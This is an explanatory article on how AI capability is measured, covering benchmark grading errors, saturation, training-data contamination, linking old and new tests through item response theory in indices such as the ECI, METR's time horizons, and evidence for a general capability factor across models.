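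The correction had a large effect on scores. OpenAI reported 51.7% for GPT-5.5 on Tiers 1 to 3 of the old version. On the corrected version, GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4, the hardest part, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3. Comparing that with GPT-5.5's old 51.7% suggests a gap of 35 points, but the gap was 13 points on Tier 4, where both models were tested on the corrected version.

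A benchmark's grading can be wrong even when its questions are sound. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six physics benchmarks. One was CritPt, on which Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The physicists reviewed 56 of its 70 problems and worked out their own solutions because they did not have the official ones. Before they repaired any questions, the model scored 82.6% on those 56 problems. If their solutions are right, most of the gap came from the original evaluation. CritPt makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index, so a 50-point difference on it changes the index by five points.

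Errors can also raise scores. SWE-Bench Pro tests models on changes to real software, and OpenAI reports in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. If models failed all the broken tasks, the highest possible score would be about 70%, yet the best models reached 80.3%. OpenAI says one reason is that some automatic checks are too weak, so an incomplete solution can pass.

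### How long benchmarks last

Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Some saturate sooner. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% to 87% in about a year and a half, partly because of the corrections.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues made a broader study of saturation for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). They collected 60 text-based benchmarks, mostly ones that large developers report often or other researchers cite often, and compared the top five models on each. Their measure is

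R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation = exp(−R²)

The saturation value is near 1 when the top five are closer together than the standard error, which is the size of difference that chance would typically produce. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks at 0.7 or more, which they call high or very high saturation. Those ratings applied to 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, though the overall trend with age was not statistically significant.

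The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They used the square root of the number of questions to stop the largest tests from dominating, so a test with 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. If the top five models on such a test score between 88% and 92%, its saturation value is 0.75, which is high. With the full 1,000 questions, the value would be 0.0001, in the lowest category. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full numbers on their sample, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. Their ranking of benchmarks by saturation is therefore more reliable than their count of saturated benchmarks.

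It also looks at each benchmark at a single moment, so it does not measure lifetimes directly. It leaves out benchmarks without up-to-date results, which probably include many that developers abandoned because they had saturated. The measure treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can count a test as saturated when the top models are all stuck at a low score.

The study found that larger tests were less saturated, as one would expect if chance hides small differences. Switching from multiple choice to open-ended answers made no meaningful difference to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues add that saturation is not always a fault, since it can mean that models have mastered the task.

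### Tests made of questions that models fail

Because old tests saturate, makers of new ones look for questions that current models get wrong. Artificial Analysis, for example, cut CritPt to a hard subset. Epoch AI went further with FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that had no known solution as of August 2026.

Keeping only questions that current models fail is sensible if the aim is to separate future models, but it distorts comparisons over time. Current models start near zero by design, and part of the later improvement in their scores may not be real. If a model solves a certain kind of question half the time, and the test's maker keeps only the ones it failed on one attempt, the same model would score about 50% on a second attempt without having improved.

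Choosing questions that models fail also collects faulty ones. Suppose 5% of the questions in a pool have wrong answer keys, and a model is marked wrong on all of those but solves 90% of the rest. It fails 14.5% of the pool. In a test made only of those failures, 34% of the questions would have wrong answer keys, up from 5% in the original pool.

Ansari and colleagues measured this effect while looking for mistakes in existing tests. On three of their benchmarks, they examined only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Of 152 such cases, 148 came from faults in the question, the official answer or the marking, and four were mistakes by the model.

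The same kind of selection affects their corrected scores. They removed 86 of the 202 physics questions in the original Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. They had looked for faults only among questions that the model failed, so removing the faulty ones was bound to raise its score. If it had earned no marks on any of the 86, removing them would by itself have raised its score to about 82%. The removals may all be justified, but nobody checked whether the model had also been given marks for matching wrong answers in the answer key, so a corrected score of this kind is best read as an upper estimate. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting the whole exam raised the scores of eight models by an average of 7 to 10 points.

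### Questions that models have seen before

A score can also rise because a developer has tuned a model to a well-known test, or because the test's questions or answers were in the model's training data, which is called contamination.

One of the best-documented cases is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. OpenAI created it in 2024 by removing faulty tasks from an older benchmark, and stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each model could reproduce the original programmers' solution or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks.

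This knowledge helps because some of the tasks are nearly impossible without it. In one, the hidden checks require a setting called edit_only, which the problem description does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and these account for 6.2 percentage points of its score. The best score on the benchmark had risen by about as much in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of the 31 solutions may have been lucky guesses, so this kind of memory added at most 6.2 points on those tasks.

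OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, which would limit a model with no inside knowledge to about 84%. The leading models were already close to that. A further gain could have come from better programming or better memory of the test, and readers could not tell which from the score alone.

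Test makers usually guard against contamination by keeping the questions private, and OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately. A private portion can also help check the rest of a test. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its solutions, but Epoch AI withholds some. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant.

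That is reassuring, but the check would not detect a modest advantage from having seen the solutions. Epoch withheld the solutions to only 53 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so a difference of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Keeping a test private does not stop it from saturating either, since models can become good enough to solve it. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, but their sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to say whether privacy delays saturation.

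Epoch AI plans to use dates instead of secrecy for FrontierMath Erdős. Solutions will become public as people or models find them, so Epoch can leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest. But the usable part of the test will shrink with every solution, and the remaining problems will tend to be the hardest.

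## Can old and new tests be put on one scale?

Old and new tests can share a scale if some models have taken both. Their scores on both show how much harder the new test is, so a tester can allow for the difference when comparing models that took only one. Educational testers call this linking, and both the ECI and the Progress Index depend on it.

### How one model links two tests

Suppose test A is old, test B is new, and both have a slope of 0.1 on the S-shaped curve. Rearranging the curve's formula turns a score into a distance between the model and the test:

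capability − difficulty = ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

Model M scored 88% on test A, which puts it 20 points above A's difficulty, and 27% on test B, which puts it 10 points below B's difficulty. Test B is therefore 30 points harder than test A.

Model N took only B and scored 50%, so its capability equals B's difficulty, 10 points above M's capability. Model K took only A and also scored 50%, which puts it 20 points below M. N is therefore 30 points ahead of K, even though they got the same score and took different tests.

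All of this depends on M's scores. If M had scored 38% on B, it would be only 5 points below B's difficulty. N's lead over M would shrink to 5 points and its lead over K to 25, even though N's and K's own scores were the same. Luck can cause part of such a change. On a 100-question test, a score of 27% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is about 2 points on this scale.

Luck averages out when many models take both tests, but a bias they share does not. Suppose some of A's questions were in M's training data, and M would otherwise have scored 73% on A. B would then be only 20 points harder than A, and N's true lead over K would be 20 points instead of 30. If most of the linking models have an unfair advantage on the old test, the new test will seem harder than it is, and models that took only the new test will seem better than they are.

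The example also assumes the slopes are known. If B's slope were 0.05, the same 27% would put M 20 points below B's difficulty, and B would be 40 points harder than A. Several models of different ability have to take B to determine which slope is right, because M's result alone is not enough.

### Linking 38 benchmarks at once

The method behind the ECI does the same thing with many tests and many models. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the scores they would have had if every model had taken every benchmark. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models do little to connect one test to another.

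Epoch AI runs five of the benchmarks itself, under consistent conditions. The other results came from outside sources, which often tested different models with different software. When a model had several results on one benchmark, Ho and colleagues used the highest. They also left out systems that developers had built around a single benchmark, because those would make the underlying model look better than it is.

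A computer then estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from the known scores. It started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible. A small penalty discouraged extreme values. The search takes a few seconds and, as Epoch AI points out in its summary, needs no new tests or user votes.

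As with Elo-style ratings, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves them unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose both a zero and a unit, which they did by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 2.65.

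They then changed parts of the method to see whether the results would hold:

- Using a different benchmark as the anchor changed the estimates very little.
- Requiring less overlap between benchmarks gave similar estimates overall, but more models came out implausibly high or low.
- Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the data about equally well.
- Dropping random sets of benchmarks, 100 times over, gave a frontier that rose by 0.43 to 0.64 units a year in 95% of cases, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis.

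The last result is the most informative, since it shows that the choice of benchmarks alone can change the measured pace by about a fifth in either direction. The true effect is probably larger. Ho and colleagues say their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a random selection from it will usually lean the same way.

They also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to well-known tests. They estimated capabilities from nine recent benchmarks that major labs report, and again from ten that the labs don't report. The estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, or about two and a half months of progress at the frontier. The difference was not statistically significant, because random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. With so few benchmarks, though, the test could easily have missed a real advantage of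 that size.

Even after linking tests, researchers still have to decide how much each benchmark counts. Item response theory normally works with individual questions, but Ho and colleagues used each model's average score on a whole benchmark because results for single questions are often unavailable. As they acknowledge, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions and answers were the same.

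### Why new tests look too hard

The method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because a low score rules out an easy test much more firmly than it rules out a very hard one.

Suppose the best model so far scores 2% on a new benchmark with a slope of 0.1. The formula puts the benchmark 39 points above the model. An estimate 20 points too high would predict a score of 0.3%, which is off by less than 2 percentage points, while an estimate 20 points too low would predict 13%, which is off by 11. The squared error is about 40 times as large for the low estimate, so fitting to the score strongly limits how low the estimate can go but barely limits how high.

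Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty can also distort the capability estimates for models. A model that later does fairly well on the benchmark gets credit for succeeding on something extremely hard, so its estimated capability may be too high. More results from the middle of the curve will correct the difficulty estimate, but they will also change the scores of the models that took the benchmark.

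### How the ECI works now

The current ECI fits the same curve differently. The older method gave one best value for each capability, but Epoch AI now uses Bayesian statistics, which produces a range of plausible values. Each capability and difficulty starts with a wide range of equally likely values, and the benchmark results narrow it. The calculation doesn't use release dates, developers or computing power.

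The program normally produces 4,000 complete sets of plausible capabilities, difficulties and slopes. It converts each set to the ECI scale with

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

where C is the model's capability on the original scale and the other two values belong to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. This gives the two anchor models exactly 130 and 150 in every set. Every other model's published score is its average across the sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

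The anchors have no intervals of their own, so any uncertainty about their capabilities becomes part of the other models' intervals. This matters most for models far from the anchors. The latest frontier score that Globaia reports, 174, is further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the other anchor. If new data moved GPT-5 up enough to increase the estimated distance between the anchors by 5%, and every other model stayed where it was on the original scale, a model at 174 would fall to about 172 after rescaling.

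The order of two models can be clear even when the intervals around their scores overlap. If both models took the same benchmarks, an error in the estimated difficulty of those benchmarks moves both scores in the same direction, so the difference between the scores can be more certain than either score.

The new method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and it gives less weight to scores near 0% or 100%. For example, if a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and results typically vary by 10 percentage points at a score of 50%, that variation corresponds to about 4 points of capability. Under Epoch AI's formula, results at 99% would typically vary by only 2 percentage points, but the curve is so flat there that this smaller variation corresponds to about 20 points of capability.

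The same concern explains why the ECI scores a model only once it has four results between 10% and 90%, whereas the paper accepted any four. A very strong new model may therefore have no score until it has taken enough difficult tests, no matter how many easy ones it has passed. Once a model qualifies, all its results count toward its score.

Some results come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running tests itself and using independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. For older benchmarks it relies more on developers' reports, so comparisons with early models may be less trustworthy.

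Two indices can use the same formula and still be on different scales. A web page titled *Epoch AI* describes a version of the ECI that Anthropic built for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results connect Anthropic's private benchmarks to the public ones, so its internal scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's published ECI scores.

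### How refits change old scores

Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so a new benchmark result for one model can change the score of another. It may also reconsider the anchors.

Two fits in the paper show the effect. The main one uses data from 2023 onwards, and the other adds about 100 older results.

| Model | Main fit | With older results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 2.61 |
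| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 2.48 |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 2.08 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 1.62 |

The order stays the same, but GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 shrinks from 1.05 units to 0.99. None of these models took a new test. The older results changed the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks, which changed the models' positions on the scale.

Converting the paper's scores to the ECI scale allows a longer comparison. With the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, the paper's main fit puts GPT-4 at 125. A year later, Globaia's copy of the ECI had GPT-4 at 122, so GPT-5's lead over it had apparently grown from 25 points to 28.

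The conversion is approximate, but it works well for some other models. It gives 129 for GPT-4o and 126 for GPT-4o mini, the same scores as in an early edition of the ECI. It gives 141 for o3-mini, compared with 140 in an October 2025 table from Epoch AI. It works less well for o3. Epoch AI described a gap of about 7 points as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but the paper's figures imply only 3, perhaps because the reasoning settings differed.

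New data may not explain the whole change in GPT-4's score. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calls the older fitting method "previous", so the method changed as well as the data. GPT-4 itself did not get worse, and comparing its old score of 125 with a new model's score from the current edition understates the gap between them by about three points.

Changing an anchor would change the scores more but matter less, because only the scale's zero and unit would change. If 130 were assigned to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the June version, GPT-4 would score 119, but its position relative to the other models would be the same.

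Estimates for the oldest models are the least reliable. Ho and colleagues left models from before 2023 out of their main fit because they had only a handful. When those models are included, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is almost twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many users felt that the earlier step was larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that users may have grown used to gradual improvement because OpenAI released several strong models between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also suggest that there may be too few early results to place GPT-3 accurately.

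### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis says its Progress Index v1 uses item response theory to estimate general capability across the company's own evaluations. Its charts use the score from each model's best effort setting. Before the index launched, the company's long-run charts used the Intelligence Index. An older Japanese edition of those charts, *AIトレンド*, still uses version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index to compare countries over time.

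The new index starts in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. That is more than a year before the first version of the Intelligence Index, so Artificial Analysis presumably tested the earliest models some time after their release.

In Raschka's chart of the Progress Index from May 2024 to 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323. Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are 31 points apart on this index and 18 apart on the Intelligence Index, but the indices have different units, so the gap isn't necessarily larger on the Progress Index.

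Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and aims to give every model the same instructions and settings, so a difference between two models' results is less likely than with the ECI to come from a difference in testing. But one company chooses all the benchmarks and how to run them, so a bias in those choices could affect the whole scale.

The most recent link between old and new tests is probably the weakest. Few models have taken the tests that were new in version 5.0 of the Intelligence Index. If the Progress Index uses those tests, their link to earlier tests depends on a small group of recent models. A mistake in that link would keep the newest models in the same order but move them all up or down relative to the models of 2023 and 2024.

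### Freezing old scores instead

An index can also keep every published score fixed. The blogger datamager built one in mid-2026 from archived Artificial Analysis results.

The model for it was the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The SAT's questions change, but some questions of known difficulty appear in more than one edition and connect the scores. (This works only while the exam stays broadly the same. When the College Board redesigned the SAT in 2016, it had to publish tables for converting old scores into new ones.)

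Reusing questions is risky with AI models because the questions can end up in training data, so datamager used the models as the fixed points. OpenAI's o1 stays at 1200, and the other old models also keep their scores. The results of these models on a new benchmark determine its difficulty, and the benchmark then helps to place newer models. On this scale, GPT-4 Turbo scores 530, GPT-5 scores 1571 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1900.

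In a replay of four versions of the Intelligence Index, adding benchmarks did not change the old scores, but the method does not allow them to change, so this isn't evidence that they were right. A better test was to measure old models again using only a new set of benchmarks. Their scores stayed within 1%, which is encouraging, though the result comes from the index's own maker and from one company's data.

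Freezing published scores also preserves any errors in them. Suppose the tester in the earlier example publishes a score for N that is 10 points above M's, then finds a grading error and raises M's result on B from 27% to 38%. A refit would cut N's lead to 5 points. A frozen index would keep the lead at 10, and models placed by comparison with N would also score 5 points too high.

Small errors can also build up from one link to the next. If each link has an independent error of about 2 points, nine links in a row have a typical combined error of about 2 × √9 = 6 points. Refitting reduces this error by using every overlap between tests, including any between the oldest and the newest. But if only a chain of intermediate models connects the oldest and newest tests, errors still build up along that chain.

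Refitting has its own drawback. It can change scores that people have already quoted, so a claim such as "model X reached 140 in March" can become false even if nothing new is learned about model X. Refitting is still better for studying history because it uses everything known so far, while a frozen scale suits contracts or rules that need a fixed threshold. An index maker can offer most of the benefits of both by refitting regularly and keeping dated copies of each edition. Readers would then need to take all the scores in a comparison from the same copy.

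Both approaches need old models that testers can still run. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can give it a new test, so it can no longer link old tests to new ones. Open-weight models can still be used because anyone with a copy of the weights can keep running them.

### The reading anomaly of 1986

Linking assumes that a test stays equally hard for everyone who takes it. That assumption failed in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of what American students know. Its 1986 results showed a sharp fall in reading scores since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. The fall, which became known as the reading anomaly, was too large to be believable over two years.

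Although the 1986 assessment reused questions from 1984, the testers had changed the order of the questions, the time allowed and the other subjects in the same booklets. In 1988 they gave the 1984 and 1986 versions to comparable, randomly chosen groups of students. Students did worse on the 1986 version, and the changes to the test explained much of the apparent decline. The investigators advised keeping a test the same when using it to measure change.

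AI benchmarks change in similar ways. If old models took a test with a limit of 100 steps and new ones had a limit of 250, a linking method that treats both as the same test will count the benefit of the extra steps as greater capability. The 1988 remedy applies here too, which means running some of the same models under both conditions.

Another way to follow the investigators' advice is to keep using one measure. OpenAI does this by measuring the perplexity of each of its models on the same collection of text. On a logarithmic scale, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the latest models below 0.8. These scores don't need to be linked, but the published series covers only OpenAI's own models.

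### A scale in human working time

The time horizon avoids linking in a different way, by using human working time as the measure of difficulty. METR (2026), a research organization in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do on their own, collects tasks in software engineering and research and records or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

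chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ln(time horizon) − ln(task length))))

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. With a slope of 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

The formula has the same form as the ECI's, but a task's difficulty is based on how long it takes people rather than on other models' results. The scale is therefore in units of time and needs no anchor model. In principle, METR can also add a new task without first giving it to old models, as long as it knows how long the task takes a person. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 40 minutes for o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

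The choice of tasks still matters. When METR revised its collection in January 2026, the horizons of old models changed as well as those of new ones. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
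| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision raised the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's from 26 to 61. METR notes that the new estimates mostly lie within the old margins of error. It also thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, even after allowing for their length. Two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, so measuring tasks by human time does not fully replace linking.

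METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to a program called Inspect. It checked the effect much as the testers of 1988 had, by running five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, and o3's was 94 and 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was longer with Inspect, at 164 minutes compared with 122. On the new set of tasks, the two programs gave almost the same horizons for the three models METR tried. METR concluded that the tasks and chance had mattered more than the software.

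METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, because some of the rest were no longer available and others would have needed major software changes or were too far from the frontier to matter. For its longest trend line, it combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models.

### What happens above the longest tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. By early 2026 it had too few of the harder ones. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". METR's progress report for February (2026) described even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated.

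Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March, was harder still to place. The Decoder reports an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, so passing or failing one more of them would change the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. METR said the result was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Reporting "at least" is sensible, but two models reported as "at least 16 hours" could have very different horizons.

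The obvious solution is to add longer tasks, but this is slow and expensive because someone has to find out how long they take people to complete. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Human working times are therefore least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most for measuring new models.

A linked index could fill the gap, since it can keep rising as long as new benchmarks arrive. Ho and colleagues found a close relationship between their capability scores and METR's original horizons, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit):

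time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The formula gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5. Both are closer to METR's revised estimates than to the original ones that Ho and colleagues used, which suggests that the two scales measure something similar. Converting an ECI score of 174 to the paper's scale and applying the formula gives a horizon of roughly 120 hours, or three working weeks. But the formula is based on models with horizons of a few hours at most, and METR's 228 tasks include too few long ones to check whether it holds for longer horizons.

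## Do AI models have one general capability?

To a first approximation, AI models have one general capability. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a single number predicts most of their results. But that number doesn't capture some consistent differences between labs, and it could predict well without measuring any single underlying ability.

Any single-number score relies on this pattern. The ECI's formula has one capability value for each model, so two models with the same value should get the same result on every benchmark, apart from chance. A weighted average like the Intelligence Index doesn't by itself imply this, but anyone who uses it to choose a model for their own work assumes that it also reflects performance on tasks outside the index.

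### How closely benchmark results agree

Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A correlation of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on another coding test does.

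Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found slightly closer agreement between benchmarks in Artificial Analysis' results from July 2026. The main sample was 96 entries, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

Principal component analysis measures how well one number can replace a whole table of results. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, which is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If there are k benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, then

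first component's share of the variation = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If the twelve benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would account for 1/12 of the variation, or 8%. If every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.79, it would account for 81%, close to the 79% that Zhu found. The second component accounted for just under 8%, less than a single benchmark's share of the variation.

Other recent studies have similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the first component accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. For comparison, when people take a range of mental tests, the first component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in their scores.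 The psychologist Charles Spearman described that pattern in 1904 and attributed it to general intelligence, which he called g.

Researchers had looked for a similar factor in AI models before 2025. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models on twelve tests and found a general factor. It accounted for 65.6% of the variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026). In 2023, Burnell and colleagues had needed three factors to describe how 29 models performed on 27 tasks. These factors, comprehension, language modeling and reasoning, were correlated with one another. As Zhu points out, the number of factors depends on both the data and the researcher's rule for when to stop adding them.

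A general capability score should also predict results that did not go into it. Ho and colleagues found a close fit between their capability estimates and METR's time horizons, which suggests that their estimates do. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The estimates accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon (R² = 0.85).

Single benchmarks generally did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 with enough data. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, while SWE-bench Verified had a negative value, meaning it predicted worse than guessing the average. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had scores on it, and a high R² is much easier to get with so few.

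### The effect of release dates

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. METR's results, for example, cover models from a version of GPT-2 released in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Epoch AI notes that models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

This effect can be large. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on each benchmark. Suppose it accounted for 60% on each of five benchmarks and the scores were otherwise unrelated. Scores on any two of them would still have a correlation of 0.6, and the first component would account for 68% of the total variation.

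Krakauer therefore subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark's scores and repeated the analysis. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. So models that do well for their age on one test also tend to do well for their age on the others, and the common factor reflects more than progress over time.

Zhu's results are less clear. Removing the effect of release date reduced the main factor's share of the variation the benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error on that change ranged from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5.

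The common factor may also be weaker among newer models. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a decline.

For anyone choosing between models released in the same month, a single score probably predicts less about their differences than the published correlations suggest, because most of those correlations include several years of progress.

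### What one number misses

Ho and colleagues also looked for benchmarks on which their capability estimates predicted scores poorly. On the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photo was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on tasks with images.

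Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* searched more broadly for such differences. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and took each model's best result across its reasoning settings. Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated each one from the five most similar models before looking for components.

The first component captured about half the variation and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was much smaller and only "borderline significant" when compared with components from random data, and the remaining components looked like noise.

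Models that scored high on the second component tended to do well on tasks such as operating a computer or doing office work, and poorly on video questions and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". The five lowest-scoring models, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI. The component is constructed to be unrelated to general capability, so a low score does not mean that a model is weak.

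Half is far below the 79% that Zhu found. One likely reason is that Epoch AI's collection covers more kinds of task and combines results from different testers, while Artificial Analysis runs its own tests uniformly. Filling in missing scores could also have made models from the same family look more alike than they are, which would exaggerate Claudiness. But the pattern matches what Ho and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified, and it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

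To test whether extra dimensions help prediction, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first using their average and then using three separate factors. For four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, the average gave an R² of 0.77 and the three factors gave 0.81. The improvement was too consistent to be chance, and it was similar for the other eight benchmarks. However, it appeared only with linear prediction methods. With methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, the average predicted better than the three factors.

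The extra dimensions seem real, but they add little to what the average already predicts. Those four benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu set in advance.

### Why a common factor need not have a single cause

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on very different tasks, so a developer that improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things.

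Benchmark scores look much the same whether models have one general capability or many separate ones. Suppose a lab adds new coding data and new chemistry data to the training of every model. Coding and chemistry scores will both rise with each release and correlate almost perfectly, even if the coding data did nothing for chemistry. Krakauer adds that labs train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and tune them for the same well-known benchmarks. Models from different labs can therefore have similar strengths even if those strengths have separate causes.

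Psychologists have had a similar argument about people for more than a century. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that mental tests correlate because each draws on many small abilities, and any two tests share some of them. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills and each test draws equally on a random 80 of them. Two tests will share about 64 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 64/80 = 0.8. That is about the correlation in Zhu's data, and it doesn't require a general ability. According to a more recent theory, mutualism, separate abilities become correlated because they help each other develop.

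Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence and thinks labs' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence. But labs might buy such data even in a deep world, if training on one kind of task also improved many others.

A better test would be to find an unusual skill that no lab has trained for and see whether the models with the highest general scores are also best at it. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model.

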